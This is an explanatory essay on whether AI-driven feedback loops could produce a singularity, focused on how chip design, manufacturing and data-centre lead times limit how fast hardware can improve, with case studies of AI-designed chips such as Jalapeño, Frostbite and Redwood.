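Any minimum time per loop removes the asymptote. If a loop takes at least three months, AI can complete no more than twenty loops in five years. Each loop adds a finite improvement, however large, so the total is finite too. Ord proves that a singularity requires both conditions to hold: generation times must shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, and the improvements must add up to infinity. Generation times that shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their sum grows without limit.

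Growth can still be very fast when each loop has a minimum length. With a three-month minimum, computing speed in the example eventually grows sixteenfold every year, or more than a millionfold in five years. Growth can even be faster than exponential. If each loop took exactly one year and squared the system's ability, a starting value of 2 would become 4, then 16, then 256, then 65,536. The growth rate would keep rising, but ability would be finite on every date.

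Standard growth equations rule out faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, because they make the rate of improvement proportional to a power of the current level. When Ord instead represents feedback as a series of loops that each take time, such growth becomes the normal case. The NBER condition can still be a good test of whether growth accelerates, but it can't show that growth approaches an asymptote.

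Ord's best guess is that an explosion would have several phases. The growth rate rises as AI gradually replaces human researchers and shortens the loops. When the loops can't get much shorter, growth settles into a steady exponential at machine speed, and later it levels off as the technology approaches its limits. This would still be dangerous, because even a tenfold speedup with no further acceleration would bring a decade's worth of change each year.

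Ord also cautions against reading too much into measured returns, because whether a process reaches a singularity depends on its entire future course. Returns above one over some period are only limited evidence that it will. The β_H of 0.2 comes from decades in which people did the research, and nobody knows whether it would hold through many more doublings.

The loops in Ord's examples take anywhere from seconds, for an AI agent that rewrites the software around itself, to decades, for a successor to today's most advanced lithography. The shortest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they probably run out of improvements quickly. The lead time for large computing projects may even be increasing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that it grows by about a year for every tenfold expansion in computing power.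 An AI chip designer could shorten the hardware loop by designing chips faster, but even if design were instant, the loop would still take as long as it takes to make the chips, install them and train a model on them.

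## How much would faster chip design speed up the hardware loop?

Several teams used AI to design whole chips in 2026 and reported design times far below the usual two to three years. Only one of the more ambitious designs has become a working AI chip so far, and it is the one that relied most on human engineers.

### Chips designed with AI

In August 2026, Architect Labs, a Palo Alto start-up, announced Redwood, a chip designed to run AI models in robots, drones and other devices with limited power. Two human architects wrote the specification. Architect Labs says its AI system then took under two weeks to write and verify all the RTL code and produce the firmware and drivers. That time seems to exclude writing the specification, and the company doesn't list a physical layout among the things the AI produced.

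Nobody has manufactured Redwood. It runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic engineers can rewire after it leaves the factory. Architect Labs reports 3.4 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, but according to R&D World, that figure compares a real Jetson with an estimate for a Redwood made on Samsung's 8-nanometre process. Peddie's *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* calls the project "a prototype and a projection". Nvidia plans to release a faster Jetson in the first half of 2027, which a manufactured Redwood would have to compete with.

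In November the company went further with Frostbite, a general-purpose processor. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes AI agents that worked on every stage from the instruction set to the final layout file. People chose 25 test programs that the chip should run well and let the agents tune the design on ten of them. The agents first wrote a 141-page proposal, which the team deleted after the first circuit design because many of its numbers were badly wrong.

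Across the 25 programs, Frostbite averages 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional processor core. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that the average falls to 3.83 times on the 15 programs the agents had never seen, and that the conventional core, which is unnamed, is a modest one like those that handle background tasks in phones. All the power figures come from models, because nobody has made this chip either.

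*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, directing a group of AI agents on evenings and weekends, took a small neural-network design from an empty folder to tape-out in five weeks. The design went on a shared production run, in which many customers split the cost of the wafers.

OpenAI's Jalapeño is a much larger chip, and it has already been built. OpenAI developed it with the chip company Broadcom for inference, which means running finished models. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and said it believed this was the fastest ever for an advanced high-performance chip of this type. OpenAI's engineers designed the architecture and Broadcom's turned it into silicon, while OpenAI's models sped up "parts of the design and optimization process". OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading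 speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says that AI helped the team explore possible implementations, shorten rounds of verification and improve the arithmetic circuits.

In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. OpenAI's nine months would begin around February 2025, so they leave out whatever the team did before then. We can't tell from either count how much time AI saved, because nobody knows how long the same team would have taken without it. Shan and colleagues think the schedule shows that AI is accelerating chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. OpenAI told them that AI shrank the chip's vector units by 8% and its matrix engine by 10%. These fairly small reductions are the only contribution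 from AI with figures attached.

### Everything after tape-out

Jalapeño has already spent longer after tape-out than OpenAI says it spent in design. By August 2026, nine months after tape-out, the team had been testing manufactured chips for about three months. OpenAI planned to start deploying the chip by the end of the year, but Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026. Shan and colleagues say production will increase gradually over 2027, with most of the output coming at the end of that year.

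Revisions take up some of this time. By August a second version of Jalapeño was in the fab, with about 25% better performance per watt than the first. Each new version has to go through the fab again, however quickly AI can redraw the circuit.

Chips already in mass production get into use faster, but still take roughly four to seven months from the fab. Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the logic part of an AI chip about 16 weeks before the chip ships, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before shipping. Installation then adds a few weeks to three months, judging by the cloud company CoreWeave.

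These times assume that the factories have spare capacity. If they don't, expanding them takes years. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho estimated the lead times in the 2025 Epoch AI article where they predicted an extra year for every tenfold increase in computing power.

| What a developer needs | Approximate investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
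| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major fab upgrade | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The fab upgrade takes two years because ASML needs 12–18 months to deliver its machines, and engineers then have to install them and raise the share of working chips to a high level. A new fab takes about three years to build, and permits and preparation add more time.

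Edelman and Ho combine these figures with a guess that investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, because the returns are too uncertain. Investors would rather expand tenfold, see what the new models earn, and then decide on the next step. As each step takes longer to build, they wait longer for that evidence. On simple extrapolation, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing power around 2030, but growing lead times delay that to around 2035. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) builds on this work and projects that, without a software explosion, a slowdown could delay some milestones in AI capability by years.

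Edelman and Ho list several ways they could be wrong. Investors might learn to judge a model's value before anyone deploys it. Builders can also beat the usual lead times, as xAI did when it completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Edelman and Ho think the added delay could be as little as four months per tenfold increase, though they still expect a slowdown.

That slowdown has not reached the leading developers yet. Edelman and Ho started from growth of about 2.2 times a year in OpenAI's spending on computing power. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put the growth at three times a year for OpenAI and four times for Anthropic. But these companies can outgrow the chip industry for a while by taking a larger share of its output. Josh You estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI computing power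 at the end of 2025. In his illustration, two developers start with a fifth of the world's supply and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples. They would hold about 80% of the total within five years.

After that, developers could grow only as fast as factories produce chips, and Edelman and Ho's longer lead times would matter much more. The industry is already growing more slowly than its largest customers. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and finds no statistically significant sign that growth has slowed further since 2024.

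### A worked example

The following example is illustrative. Suppose that design takes 24 months, at the short end of the range that Sequoia Capital gives, and that everything after it takes 12. Each trip around the loop makes chips 30% better. Improvements of 30% add up to a doubling after about 2.64 loops, so

doubling time = length of loop × ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ length of loop × 2.64

The first three rows of the table use the assumed durations. The other rows use Jalapeño's dates, with OpenAI's nine months of design and an end point of either the planned first deployment in late 2026 or the bulk of production in late 2027.

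| Case | Design (months) | After design (months) | Whole loop (months) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed durations | 24 | 12 | 36 | 95 |
| Design cut to one month | 1 | 12 | 13 | 34 |
| Instant design | 0 | 12 | 12 | 32 |
| Jalapeño, to first deployment | 9 | 13 | 22 | 58 |
| Design cut to one month | 1 | 13 | 14 | 37 |
| Jalapeño, to bulk production | 9 | 25 | 34 | 90 |
| Design cut to one month | 1 | 25 | 26 | 69 |

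With the assumed durations, cutting design to a month makes the loop nearly three times as fast. Eliminating that last month would save only one more month per loop, because manufacturing and deployment set the kind of minimum generation time that Ord describes. Cutting design from Jalapeño's nine months to one makes the loop about 1.6 times as fast if it ends at first deployment, and only about 1.3 times as fast if it ends at bulk production.

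A company that released chips every 13 months might also gain less than 30% with each generation. Some of the improvement between generations comes from new manufacturing processes, and finishing a chip design early doesn't make those arrive sooner.

The example also assumes that a company works on only one chip at a time, whereas real companies overlap their designs. OpenAI was deep in development of its second chip and had begun planning a third before it installed the first. A company whose chips take three years each can still release one every year if it starts a new one every year. You notes that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which means a doubling about every 32 months. The industry has therefore been improving its chips as fast as the company in the example would with instant design.

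Overlapping the development of successive chips doesn't shorten the feedback loop. If a chip takes three years to go from first design to use, the AI that helps start its design must run on chips whose design began at least three years earlier. Faster design would let each new chip benefit from more recent AI, even if the company didn't release chips more often.

### Better designs from the same fabs

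AI could design better chips as well as speed up the design process. A better design gets more useful work out of the same factories. In OpenAI's tests on three publicly available models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as the Nvidia systems it was compared with. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI is short of data-centre power rather than money, so a more efficient chip could let it serve more users from the same electricity supply.

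Shan and colleagues watched the test runs, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin chips a fairer comparison, and Jalapeño also produced more output per megawatt than Rubin. But Rubin's peak speed is about 30% higher on a similarly sized piece of silicon made with the same generation of manufacturing technology. If wafers were scarcer than power, Jalapeño's advantage might be smaller.

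OpenAI's engineers devised an architecture that moves less data, and much of Jalapeño's advantage seems to come from it. So Jalapeño is better evidence for the value of good design than for the value of AI as the designer. The wider industry has made similar gains. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Better chips and better software for running models may each explain part of the difference.

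Cheap design could also make it worthwhile to build a chip for a single model. Architect Labs has the same "designless" plan as Ricursive, according to The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M*. But a chip made for today's model would arrive a year or more after tape-out, and developers may have replaced the model by then. OpenAI's Jalapeño instead runs models from several developers, and OpenAI says the design can adapt as model architectures change. An FPGA avoids the wait because engineers can load a new design straight away, but Redwood runs on one at only 250 megahertz, a fraction of the clock speed of a typical manufactured AI chip.

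Better design also can't supply the other parts a chip needs. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits beside the processor), but only about 12% of the most advanced logic wafers. Packaging has become less scarce since, but TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* says that memory is now the main limit. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* reports that 3-nanometre wafers have become scarce too. A chip designer could find a way to use less memory, but would still have to wait for memory makers to produce the rest.

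### Can AI speed up manufacturing?

AI might also shorten the stages after tape-out. It already helps with the software that new chips need. The Jalapeño team used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to get three unfamiliar models running at high performance within two months. Edelman and Ho suggest that robots could speed up construction and that AI could plan projects better, though they call both ideas very speculative. Some parts of the supply chain can expand quickly without much help from AI. TSMC's capacity for the advanced packaging used in AI chips rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later.

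An engineer who develops AI systems for a chip factory argued in an online forum against a large speedup. The engineer estimated that if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed starting tomorrow, leading-edge manufacturing capacity would grow by about 17–18% a year over the next two to three years, instead of 14%. That estimate also allows for the arrival of capable humanoid robots. At those rates, capacity would double in a little over four years rather than a little over five.

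The engineer argued that AI could analyse defects much faster but would still have to wait for them to appear. A wafer goes through thousands of steps, which can take months, and no simulation captures how those steps affect one another. Some faults appear only in mass production. Leading fabs have historically needed one to two years of such trial and error to get a new process working well. Building and equipping a fab also takes time, since ASML's lithography machines take four to five months to assemble and concrete needs about a month to reach full strength. Robots would add little inside a modern fab, because machines already do nearly everything there except maintenance and repair.

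The engineer called the 20–30% improvement in the growth rate a guess. It covers only a few years, during which machines already on order would determine much of the supply. It also assumes that AI works faster than people but doesn't invent a different way to make chips. The engineer would reconsider if ASML roughly tripled its output within two years, or if AI could predict a fab's defects without test wafers. Both seem less far-fetched over a decade than over two years.

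AI chip production can also grow faster than fab capacity. If AI chips used 12% of advanced wafers in 2025, their production could grow about eightfold without new fabs by displacing phone and computer processors. Packaging and memory production would have to keep up, and those factories also take time to build. *AI瓶颈大辩论*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that fabs and advanced packaging lines take 24 to 36 months to build and certify. Suppliers committed to their latest expansion around the start of 2026, so they can't deliver the extra chips in volume until 2028 at the earliest.
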